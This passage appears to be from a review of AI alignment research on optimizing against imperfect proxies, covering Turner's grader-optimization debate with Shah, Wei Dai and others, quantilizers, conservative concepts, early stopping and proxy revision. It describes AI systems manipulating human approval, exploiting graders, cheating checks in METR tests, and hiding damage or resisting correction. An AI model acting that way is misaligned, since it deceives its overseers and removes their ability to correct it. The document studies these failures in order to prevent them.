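These results concern text conversations, where an AI's speed helps most, so they may overstate its advantage in person. People can also change their minds without being misled. If the AI succeeds by supplying more information, some of the change may be what good advice should produce. Measuring how far people moved can't show whether they were misled or well advised, which is a practical version of Byrnes's problem with defining manipulation.

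A planner that maximizes human approval gets the same score whether it finds a plan people already approve of or changes their minds about one. Suppose 60% of people would approve of plan A and 50% of plan B after reading a neutral description. If a conversation could raise approval of B by 15 points and of A by only 2, the planner would choose B and hold the conversation. Designers could remove this incentive by using only judgments that people make before they talk to the AI. But people would then have to judge complicated plans without help that might let them understand them.

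Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, argues that evaluating options safely requires an account of correct reasoning. An evaluator that copies human judgment, however accurately, can fall for the same bad arguments that people do. To avoid this, it would need to identify which arguments *should* change its judgment.

Such accounts exist for a few subjects. A correctly written proof-checking program accepts only valid proofs, even if someone searches through a trillion attempts for an invalid one that it would accept. Nobody has an equivalent for moral and philosophical arguments, where people disagree about what makes an argument good as well as about its premises. Wei Dai's proposal therefore replaces the search for a True Name of human values with a search for a True Name of good reasoning. An exact account of good reasoning would be more valuable, because it could help settle unfamiliar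 cases and distinguish advice from manipulation, but there is little reason to think it would be easier to find.

Such an account would also have to address what people should want after discovering that their values rest on a mistaken picture of the world, a question Wei Dai raised but did not answer in the 2012 essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans*.

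## Does an AI that holds the concept as a value need a robust score?

An AI needs an exact concept of a good outcome if it searches for the plan that scores highest under that concept. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that AIs don't have to work that way. In three essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he distinguishes an AI that wants diamonds from one that wants its diamond-making plans to score well. He thinks an AI that wants diamonds can make plenty of them with an imperfect concept, while an AI that wants high scores will exploit any scorer people could realistically build.

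### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high score

Turner calls the part that scores plans a *grader*. In *grader optimization*, an agent's main or only goal is to find plans that the grader scores highly. An agent can use a grader without having that goal. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but his goal is a fun day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

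The definition is about what the finished agent wants, so it doesn't cover developers who use a grader to train an agent. It also doesn't require the agent to tamper with a physical device. For example, an agent could optimize for how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it, even though Einstein is dead.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. In the other, she makes him care about working hard. Both boys study at first. As the boy who cares about her ratings gets cleverer, he notices that she unconsciously rates plans higher if they keep him near the gym, because she has a crush on the gym teacher. Eventually he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million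 instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to do this, because scribbling symbols isn't hard work.

Suppose a diamond-making AI has two ideas. It could improve its crystal-growing method, which would yield five more kilograms of diamond. Or it could simulate a superintelligence in detail, which would persuade the AI during its evaluation that this plan would yield a billion tonnes, when it would yield none.

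| Step | AI that wants high evaluations | AI that wants diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Question it asks | Which plan will the grader score highest? | Which plan will lead to the most diamonds? |
| Prediction about the simulation | The grader will report a billion tonnes | The simulation will fool the evaluation, and there will be no new diamonds |
| How it treats the false score | As a success | As a failure |
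| What it does next | Runs the simulation | Improves the crystal-growing method |

Both AIs understand the trap equally well. The one that wants diamonds avoids the trap only because it recognizes it from a brief description. Turner accepts that the simulated argument might fool this AI too if it thought through the plan step by step, but he claims it has no reason to start doing so.

### Giving up on a grader for every plan

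Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Checking a plan is often easier than devising one, but not when the planner knows how the grader works and designs the plan to mislead it. He also opposes adding more graders, because part of the system would still be trying to trick the rest.

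He thinks the problem is about as bad for simple goals as for complicated ones. A superintelligent planner would exploit even a grader that scores plans for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause. The information bound of Marklund and colleagues doesn't cover diamond, because diamond has a short definition, but this objection still applies. The grader would have to recognize diamond in the AI's prediction of the future, and a search could find plans where the AI predicts wrongly or the grader misidentifies diamond.

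Turner makes the same objection to an agent that compares every possible plan using a fixed formula. In his example, the formula gives each plan the score that enhanced humans would assign after studying it for 5,000 years. Some plan would contain events that impair their judgment and make them return an enormous number. Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error if he still couldn't evaluate the plan safely. Turner answered that this fails unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

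Turner allows some exceptions. A grader that gives one point to a single specified plan and zero to all others can't be exploited, but its designers must already know the plan. Graders can also work when an agent has only a few possible actions. He is pessimistic about using a grader to find good plans that people could not have come up with themselves.

### Values with gaps

In Turner's account, a value is a collection of influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. Past rewards formed these shards, and each is active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. Without the last habit, they would still value candy. Similarly, two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about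 learning.

Turner therefore thinks it makes no literal sense to "maximize" a value of this kind. A value is part of how someone decides, and it may not assign numbers to outcomes. The input that most strongly activates a person's candy circuits would probably be bizarre, even though the person does want candy. Turner doubts that a brain scan would reveal a True Name of the person's values.

A serious gap can also do little harm if the agent knows about it. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and isn't already there, he will avoid the home and try to change.

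He also compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds, but doesn't expect an AI that wants high evaluations of diamond-making to make any. Turner concludes that the type of difference between two goals matters more than how close they seem.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view, pointed out a drawback. If influences depend on context, a desire that an AI learned in one situation may fail to appear in another where people need it. An AI that avoids harming people while running a laboratory might not do so while running an economy.

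### Choosing what to think about

Turner's third claim is that an agent's values also guide its thinking. An agent that can predict the results of its own thinking will decide what to think about next in the same way it makes any other decision. An AI that wants diamonds expects more of them from studying crystal growth than from imagining a hostile superintelligence, so it studies crystal growth. It also won't search through every possible plan, because it can predict that such a search would end in a plan that fools it.

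Turner suggests that such an agent might start with a plan to do nothing and think of five changes, drawing on a learned sense of which changes are plausible. It adopts the first change that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, then thinks of five more, and stops when it can't find an improvement. Turner accepts that the agent will still overrate some plans because of the optimizer's curse, but he expects the errors to be small, as they are for a person who chooses among three research projects.

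The benefit would depend on how many bad plans the agent can recognize in advance. In the million-plan example, the scorer passed all 10 excellent plans and about 100 poor ones. If the agent's habits of thought steered it away from 99 of the poor plans, a random choice among the rest would be excellent 10 times out of 11. If they steered it away from only 50, the choice would be excellent one time in six.

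An agent that never looks for mistakes can still make terrible ones. In an example from tailcalled, another participant in the discussions, the boy who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that this could happen, and added that one value can distort how a person applies another. For example, someone who desires luxury might come to see buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that their altruism supports buying it. He expects this kind of motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent is smart enough to settle conflicts among its values.

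### Will capable AIs be built this way?

Many of the objections are about whether developers can and will build agents like this. Wei Dai argued that an agent that has ruled out some plans still picks the best of those that remain, so it can still choose one that fools it. He also expected an AI that doesn't search as hard as possible to lose to a rival that does. Turner replied that describing ordinary thinking as a restricted search hides how it works, since he usually considers at most three plans and puts most of his effort into coming up with them. He also thinks exhaustive search is wasteful, because an agent that looks for traps has to spend effort defending itself against them.

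His reply works against checking every plan, which no real system could do anyway. It works less well against a search that is far wider than a person's but far from complete. KataGo became superhuman by looking many moves ahead, even though its evaluations had flaws that opponents could exploit. Another critic similarly argued that if planning is effective, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, so researchers will need ways to make them safe.

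Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because something must have selected those few from all the possibilities. The plans may be safe if they resemble ones people have tried before, but eventually people will want new ones. If the selection was weak, the AI probably isn't very capable.

Shah also asked why Turner's planning sketch wasn't itself a grader-optimizer, since it keeps changing a plan to increase the output of a component that counts predicted diamonds. Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would instead score plans by that component's predicted future output. For example, if an AI thought of a way to trigger a numerical error that made its future evaluations infinite, it would adopt the idea if it scored plans by predicted evaluations, but reject it if it scored them by predicted diamonds. Turner said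 he was still somewhat confused about exactly how to distinguish the two.

The sketch is still vulnerable to errors in its current predictions. Its loop considers only five changes at a time, but over a thousand rounds it may compare 5,000, and each change it accepts can build on an earlier mistake. Turner's distinction removes the incentive to corrupt the evaluation, but repeated selection still tends to accumulate errors.

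The longest dispute was about training. Shah asked how developers would give an AI the desire for diamonds. If an AI in training puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera and the developers reward it because they don't notice, they strengthen a desire for pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward it for diamonds it made while thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks", and later find that it is filling the universe with quartz. Shah thinks people have to evaluate an AI's behaviour accurately to give it the right values, just as they do to build a good grader. He sees both as versions of one problem, which is that it's hard to judge what a capable AI is doing.

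Foster replied that developers have to give the AI the goal they intended whether it wants diamonds or optimizes for a grader, but with a grader they also have to make sure that no plan can fool it. Turner added that training rewards have to be accurate only in the situations that arise, and only until the AI is capable enough to guide its own development, while a grader has to be accurate about every plan the AI might think of.

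Turner summarized the disagreement by rating how hard each step would be, in his own view and in what he took to be Shah's.

| Step | AI that wants high evaluations | AI that wants diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI that goal | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard |
| Getting good results once it has the goal | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard | Turner: hard. Shah: hard |

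Shah said he still had no definition of grader optimization clear enough to show which step of Turner's argument he rejected. But he had conceded that an 80% solution to the problem of judging plans might be enough to instill good values, while a grader might need a solution better than 99%. If so, Turner's approach has an advantage, even if both depend on the same underlying problem. Nobody in the exchange proposed a way to measure these percentages.

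Shah also thought Turner was comparing his design with an unnecessarily weak grader. If a grader sees only a finished plan, such as "make this DNA sequence and release it in a pond", the planner can easily hide the plan's purpose. A better grader would see all the reasoning that led to the plan. It would also reject plans to search for errors in the grader, and plans that made the planner much more powerful without improving the grader.

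### What would follow if they were?

Other objections apply even if developers build an AI that wants diamonds. Shah imagined this AI saving energy by letting a few more impurities into its crystals. With enormous fleets of factories, even a 0.001% gain is large, so the AI spends time working out how impure a crystal can be and still count as diamond. In effect, its search for efficiency is also a search for errors in its concept of diamond. Small changes could add up, since a thousand changes that each replaced a thousandth of the remaining carbon would leave only about 37% of the original carbon.

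Foster answered that this AI would see the danger and act on it. It could look for savings that don't raise the question, or refuse to lower its standard until it could commit to going no further. He tentatively guessed that it would accept about as much impurity as it had learned to expect when it first formed the concept. Shah agreed that an AI able to reflect on its values would try to avoid mistakes in them. But he thought that a grader-optimizer with the same ability would protect its grader similarly, and that Foster's answer therefore didn't favour either design.

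Steven Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation has a True Name, objected that Turner's account leaves out the programmer. If she and the AI both want diamonds but have different concepts of a diamond, the AI may find an option that looks to her like an exploit and to the AI like a brilliant way to make more diamonds. Having the AI want diamonds, instead of using a grader, removes the conflict within the AI but moves the mismatch from between the programmer and the grader to between the programmer and the AI.

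After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In his third essay, he responds to a similar objection from someone else by denying that the mismatch is a case of the optimizer's curse. For example, he says, if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks they disagree about. Foster argued that an AI with slightly wrong values has no special reason to widen the gap between its values and human ones, and will resist further drift. Shah answered that a grader-optimizer has no special reason to widen the gap between evaluations and diamonds either. In Shah's view, the search simply leads to whatever scores highest in both cases.

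Byrnes is right that an AI can sincerely want the wrong thing. The child's taste in coffee is harmless because it doesn't determine the world's coffee supply. Turner himself says an AI with bad values would kill people. His distinction rules out one way a correct concept could fail, the AI deliberately fooling itself, but it doesn't settle how far the AI's concept can differ from the human one before the results become unacceptable. The earlier mathematics suggests this depends on where the two concepts differ and how strongly the AI optimizes there.

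An AI's values might also change as it becomes more capable. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique of Turner's plan for training a diamond-making AI, raises this concern and also the concern that training will produce some stand-in for the intended goal. Turner replied that an AI that wants diamonds will reject any change it predicts will make it stop wanting them, because then there would be fewer diamonds. He considers this a strong argument but agrees that the process could go wrong, and would like to see a mathematical theory of how conflicts between values are resolved.

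His reply covers only changes the AI can foresee. Shah pointed out that if people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness, even though none of them would want to. An AI gaining new abilities would similarly need good judgment about changes to itself before it had any experience of them.

### People who fool themselves

Humans are evidence that minds can work without maximizing the output of a grader. Wei Dai thinks they are also evidence that such minds are unsafe. People sincerely trying to answer hard questions have invented harmful religions and ideologies and then fallen for them. He cites the Heaven's Gate cult as an example.

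Turner attributed most such cases to other people who design ideas to win converts, or to a kind of natural selection among ideas. He said the example of religion made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. But he didn't think this affected his original point that searching for the highest evaluation makes the problem far worse.

Wei Dai's stronger argument is that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much searching as the society does, and societies regularly produce dangerous ideas even though each person considers only a few. Suppose one in a million lines of thought leads to a harmful but convincing idea. Someone who follows a hundred new lines of thought a year would take 10,000 years on average to encounter one. An AI that follows a billion a year would encounter about a thousand a year, and would need to recognize nearly all of them to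 be as safe as the person.

This argument doesn't require the AI to want to be fooled, so Turner's point about incentives doesn't answer it. An AI might be much better than people at spotting bad arguments, or might check its important decisions more carefully, but its safety would then depend on that skill or care. Wei Dai hopes that an account of correct reasoning would at least show which ideas are dangerous to think about.

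### Robustness without an attacker

A related debate is about whether an AI's safety properties must withstand deliberate attack when nobody is attacking. Chatbots need this protection because some users try hard to make them misbehave. The participant who raised the question doubted that the same standard applied to powerful AI in general, because if an AI is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake.

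One reply was that a system's own planner will tend to find the errors in its score. Many game-playing systems combine a world model that predicts the results of moves, a network that suggests promising moves, and a network that rates positions. The planner searches for the sequence of moves that leads to the highest rating, so if the rating network wrongly rates fake diamonds highly, the planner will tend to find fake diamonds. The participant who made this argument thought language models might be an exception, because they have no separate planner, and invited others to describe any system that could exceed human performance without this kind of robustness. FAR.AI makes a similar argument about helper models, but there the pressure toward exploiting errors comes from training.

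A defender of Turner's position answered that a planner is a tool the AI uses, not an independent agent inside it, so the AI can choose what to look for. Making fake diamonds takes a different process from making real ones. The AI could use its planner to find loopholes in its own concept of a diamond, but that doesn't mean it will, because throughout training it earned rewards for thinking about how to make real diamonds and never had reason to look for such loopholes.

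The other side replied that training might reward that habit. If the AI finds a flaw in its rating network every 100 training steps, and the developers' corrections take 50 steps to repair it, the habit that found the flaw earns high ratings half of the time. The corrections then change the ratings but don't discourage the habit. The AI might keep it and find new flaws once it leaves the training environment. The defender thought the habit would lose influence to habits that earn rewards more consistently. Who is right depends on the details of training, and neither side offered an experiment.

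The debate separates two standards of robustness. If an AI will use any plan that its concept overrates, the concept has to be right on every plan the AI could find. On Turner's view, it has to be right only on the plans the AI will think through. The second standard is much easier to meet but harder to test, because testers would need to know how the AI decides what to think about as well as how it judges plans.

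### What trained models have done so far

The experiments with reward models give Turner some support. The policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained against a reward model exploited far fewer of its mistakes than an attacker trained to look for them did. Training against a grader therefore doesn't automatically produce a system that looks for the grader's errors. But those policies were small and may not have been able to work out how to exploit the reward model.

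More capable agents sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task. In some of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to pass the check without doing the work. This is evidence against assuming that training on a task produces a system that cares only about the task.

The cheating doesn't show that the model wanted a high score in Turner's sense, because it could also be a collection of tricks that had earned rewards in the past. Foster uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin, to describe the kind of test that could tell these explanations apart. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that wants the coin behaves just like one that wants to reach the right-hand end, until someone moves the coin. Researchers could likewise give a model an unfamiliar check that none of its old tricks would fool. A model that has only those tricks should stop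 cheating, while one that wants the score should look for a new way to get it.

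## Does optimizing less keep the concept reliable?

Turner proposes changing what an AI wants. A more modest proposal is to keep the imperfect concept and limit how hard anyone optimizes against it. Image generators give some reason for optimism about imperfect concepts. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace points to a website where a neural network generates pictures of people who don't exist. Nearly all the pictures look like ordinary human faces.

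Grace uses the faces to answer Yudkowsky's argument about a future without boredom, which she says shows only what happens when someone deletes a whole component. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Networks that learn from many examples rarely make that kind of mistake, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

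Grace therefore treats safety as depending on how much an AI's values differ from its trainer's. People's values differ too, so an AI's could differ somewhat from its trainer's without making the future worse than one shaped by another person. Nobody knows how large a difference would be acceptable. Grace expects the difference to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended values.

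### Typical faces and top-scoring faces

Critics replied that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that scores highest as a face. One critic compared this to writing essays. Someone who wants an excellent essay has to judge quality accurately, including the quality of the essay they rate highest, and being able to write typical essays helps them little.

Suppose one in 1,000 images from a face generator is malformed, and a classifier rates one in ten of the malformed images above every normal face. A single image is malformed 0.1% of the time, but the top scorer out of 10,000 is malformed about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that the pool contains at least one of these overrated images.

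In Salvatore and colleagues' experiment with CLIP, the images that matched a bedroom caption looked like noise, which supports the critics. Classifiers learn the boundaries between categories, but that isn't enough information to generate a realistic example of any category.

The network behind Grace's faces is a more complicated case, because its training did optimize against a learned score. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, while the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest images. One critic predicted that if developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces would become strange. That would match the experiments with reward models, where the proxy stayed fixed while the policy changed.

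Grace's defenders answered that a planner could combine a scorer with a model of plausible plans. Some image generators work this way, using a classifier to steer an image toward a category while a second model keeps it realistic. The critic accepted that this helps, but thought it trades quality for typicality. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to steer to a good face. People also recognize faces almost perfectly but often can't recognize a good plan.

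Protein design involves the same choice. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so searching for the one that a learned model scores highest can lead far from any protein in the model's training data. A designer can reduce that risk by considering only sequences that a second model rates as plausible, and by making several candidates instead of only the top scorer. Lab tests then measure each candidate's true value. A failed candidate usually does little harm, whereas few plans for an energy grid can be tested this way.

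### Quantilizers

Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't ensure that it will use modest methods. In an example from Taylor et al. (2016), an AI that has to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource it can find to make sure that it has made them and that its sensors aren't faulty. Having the AI accept the first plan that is good enough doesn't solve this either. If it needs a 99.9% chance of making some number of paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible.

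Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the choice of action instead. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

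With *q* = 0.01, every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and all other actions become impossible. No harmful action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. For any *q*, the limit is 1/*q* times the trusted distribution's expected harm, however wrong the score is.

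For example, suppose the engineers at a diamond laboratory choose a plan that destroys the building one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on their choices destroys it at most one time in 10,000, even if its scorer ranks every such plan highest. But if the engineers chose such plans one time in 50, the limit would be 200%, which gives no protection.

A KL penalty doesn't cap each action in this way, so rare exploits with heavy-tailed errors can get past it. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar cap. An option can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so it wins at most *n* times as often as it would come up in a single draw. Picking the best of 100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100. Overoptimization can still happen under this cap, as Gao and colleagues' curves show, because the selected answers can be worse than the starting model's without being 100 times as harmful.

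Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost, but it still gives up some performance when the score is good. In the earlier example with independent normal values and errors, an option from the top 1% has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The loss is larger in the million-plan example. The top 1% contains 10,000 plans, only ten of them excellent, so the quantilizer finds an excellent plan one time in 1,000, while picking at random from the plans that passed found one about one time in eleven.

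MIRI's summary also discusses whether an AI could get around its own limit by building a maximizer to do the work. This is an effective way to get a good enough result, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it if people rarely do. If engineers delegate such a task to a maximizer once in 100,000 times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000 times. This protection weakens as people delegate more work to powerful AI systems.

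Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and long plans have a related problem. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the AI quantilizes each one separately with *q* = 0.01. Each step can become at most 100 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become 10²⁰ times as likely (100¹⁰). The AI could follow a plan that no person would, even though each step looks fairly normal. Quantilizing whole plans restores the limit of 100, but developers need a trusted distribution of whole plans to do it.

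### What the guarantee assumes

The limit applies to harm alone, so developers have to measure harm separately from hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why by splitting true value into the score and a remainder the score leaves out. If the remainder is never positive and averages at least −*k* in the human demonstrations, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. With *k* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.01, the score overstates true value by at most 2 on average.

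This changes if the remainder can be positive. Suppose 99% of the engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. These hidden effects average zero, so the engineers' overall results match the score exactly. But if the scorer ranks the harmful plans highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and loses 99. Carey proves that if the remainder can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy with any guarantee.

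Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments with deliberately flawed scores. A car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, so the maximizer parked on a hill. A one-legged robot was scored on leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

Quantilizers, which imitated only the human attempts with the highest scores, did better than the maximizers in all three environments. Compared with imitating all the human attempts, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball. Pinball was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. One possible reason for the pinball result is that the top 1% of the 380 human games is only about four games. An imitator that learns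 from so few examples may copy them badly, while the guarantee assumes that it samples from them exactly.

### Conservative concepts

Another approach limits what counts as a success. Taylor et al. imagine teaching an AI to make screwdrivers by showing it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest classifier that separates them may also accept a tiny screwdriver, which might be cheaper to make. If the AI makes whatever the classifier is most confident about, it will probably find an edge case, because the other objects included few near-screwdrivers.

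A *conservative concept* draws its boundary closely around the known examples. If the boundary is too close, it accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers the AI has already seen, and the AI can't make any more. Taylor et al. want a boundary loose enough to allow new screwdrivers, but close enough that an AI told to make a screwdriver makes a fairly average one.

A concept can set tight limits on every measurement and still include a very odd object. Suppose it includes any screwdriver whose 20 measurements all lie between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the examples. An AI that minimizes cost may choose the cheapest allowed value for each measurement. If the measurements vary independently, only about one ordinary screwdriver in 10⁴⁰ would be that extreme on all 20. The concept therefore also has to depend on whether the combination of measurements is typical.

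Taylor et al. consider training a second network to tell the AI's screwdrivers from real ones, as in the face generator. This may be too strict, because the network could reject a good screwdriver if the AI lacks the exact shade of paint. They also suggest comparing objects only on their important features and using a detector for unusual cases, but the network that picks out the features could have its own adversarial inputs. In 2016, conservative concepts had no formal guarantee, and Taylor et al. were unsure whether "conservative" had a natural definition.

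### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the true value starts to fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. Every reward then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

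Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward at first. But the space of possible behaviours has edges. For example, the probability of an action can't fall below zero. When the policy reaches an edge, training continues along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may now lower the true reward.

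Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They can measure how much the proxy rises for each unit of change in behaviour, as a share of the fastest rise possible. As long as that share stays above the sine of θ, the true reward cannot be falling. They should therefore stop when the share drops below 17% if θ is 10 degrees, 50% if it is 30 degrees, or 87% if it is 60 degrees. If each further change in behaviour raises the proxy by less than the last, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point along the training path.

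Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule stops optimization as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one is still rising.

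The guarantee depends on the angle θ being large enough. If the developers underestimate θ, the harm may be as great as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or by having experts judge behaviour directly. This is hard for a learned concept because θ covers every behaviour the AI could show, while experts mostly judge familiar ones. Aouad and colleagues' KL budget, which grows with the amount of preference data, has a similar problem because it assumes a proxy that extrapolates ideally.

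### Revising the score

All these methods keep the same score throughout. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens if a person can change it. In the paper's model, the person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure.

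| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true value peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The result holds for any optimization method the robot uses.

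The person can avoid this loss by regularly revising the proxy to include the attributes that would add the most value per unit of resources in the current state. In the example, a unit of resources spent on revenue or engagement at first adds about seven times as much value as one spent on diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is a good choice. When all four attributes reach 5, a unit adds the same value wherever it is spent, and the person should stop. If the robot overshoots and raises revenue and engagement to 6.5, the proxy should switch to diversity and well-being.

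For each revision to improve true value, four things have to hold:

- *The person knows what matters most now.* They don't need to write down a complete formula for their values. But they have to compare the attributes in the proxy with the ones they left out, taking account of what each costs in resources.
- *The robot wastes nothing.* It can sacrifice well-being for revenue, but can't destroy well-being for no gain. Without this condition, the only safe choice is to turn the robot off immediately.
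- *The robot is slow enough.* Each proxy is reliable only near the state where the person chose it. If the robot takes four days to leave that region, the person can check every four days, but a robot 100 times faster would require a check about every hour.
- *The robot stays correctable.* It can't prevent the person from changing the proxy or turning it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If the person also revises the proxy at each step to trade the least valuable attribute for the most valuable, the process reaches the best possible state. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many attributes, some of them unknown.

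The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Designers leave community well-being out of the proxy because it is very hard to measure, yet they have to notice when it becomes the attribute that matters most. This method would fail if the robot hid its damage, as in the vault example. The model also assumes that the person judges the current state correctly, so it doesn't cover a robot that influences that person's judgment.

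### Choosing the limit

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because the breaking point can't be found in advance. They also note that a system can change its environment. This could move the breaking point during training or after release. Goldilocks' Law doesn't locate the breaking point either.

The methods above can be used without knowing the breaking point, but they require other information that may be just as hard to get. A quantilizer's developers need to know how much harm the trusted distribution causes. If engineers have carried out 1,000 plans without a disaster, the developers can be about 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 0.3%. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's rate could still be as high as 30%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need a record of about 30,000 plans without a disaster. The record would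 also have to remain relevant, and it might not, because the same plans could be more dangerous when carried out by a much faster AI.

This is still easier to check than the angle between two rewards or whether a person can notice every hidden loss. So a quantilizer has the most usable guarantee of these methods, if people have a long record of doing similar work safely.

### Competition and unfamiliar solutions

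A developer who limits optimization may lose to one who doesn't. Wei Dai made this objection to Turner's agents, and it applies more directly to a quantilizer, which ignores how its score ranks actions within the top 1%. AI Impacts offers a partial answer. If maximizing a slightly wrong goal causes bad results, the AI's users will suffer some of them, so they have a reason to prefer systems that optimize less. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

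This answer works best when the harm falls on whoever uses the AI. A company whose AI ruins its own product will probably switch to a milder one. But a trading firm whose AI makes money by destabilizing the market may keep it, because most of the harm falls on others. AI Impacts accepts that this could lead to more goal-directed AI than is best for society. Market incentives may therefore prevent the most obvious failures of strong optimization but not the most harmful ones.

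The trusted distribution may also not contain the solutions people want. Suppose human researchers would propose a particular cure for a disease only one time in a million. Even if the cure had a perfect score, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 10,000. For the quantilizer to choose it every time, *q* would have to be one in a million, which raises the limit on the chance of harm to a million times the researchers' rate. That limit would stay below 1% only if the researchers proposed something harmful less than once in 100 million times.

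In general, the limit on harm is the rate of harmful plans divided by *q*, and finding a rare solution reliably requires *q* to be about as small as the solution's rate. Quantilization therefore suits problems where people already produce good answers fairly often and very bad ones almost never, such as routine engineering, but it works poorly for finding something nobody has thought of. One of Grace's critics raised the same concern about planners that favour typical plans, arguing that most good futures would also look strange to people today.

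As a compromise, developers could expand the trusted distribution gradually by quantilizing, keeping the plans that worked, and treating those as the new trusted distribution. But each round with *q* = 0.01 can multiply the expected harm by another 100, so after three rounds it could be a million times the original. People could prevent this by checking the results of each round and removing harmful plans, but they would need to recognize the harm before the next round begins, including harm that appears only years later.
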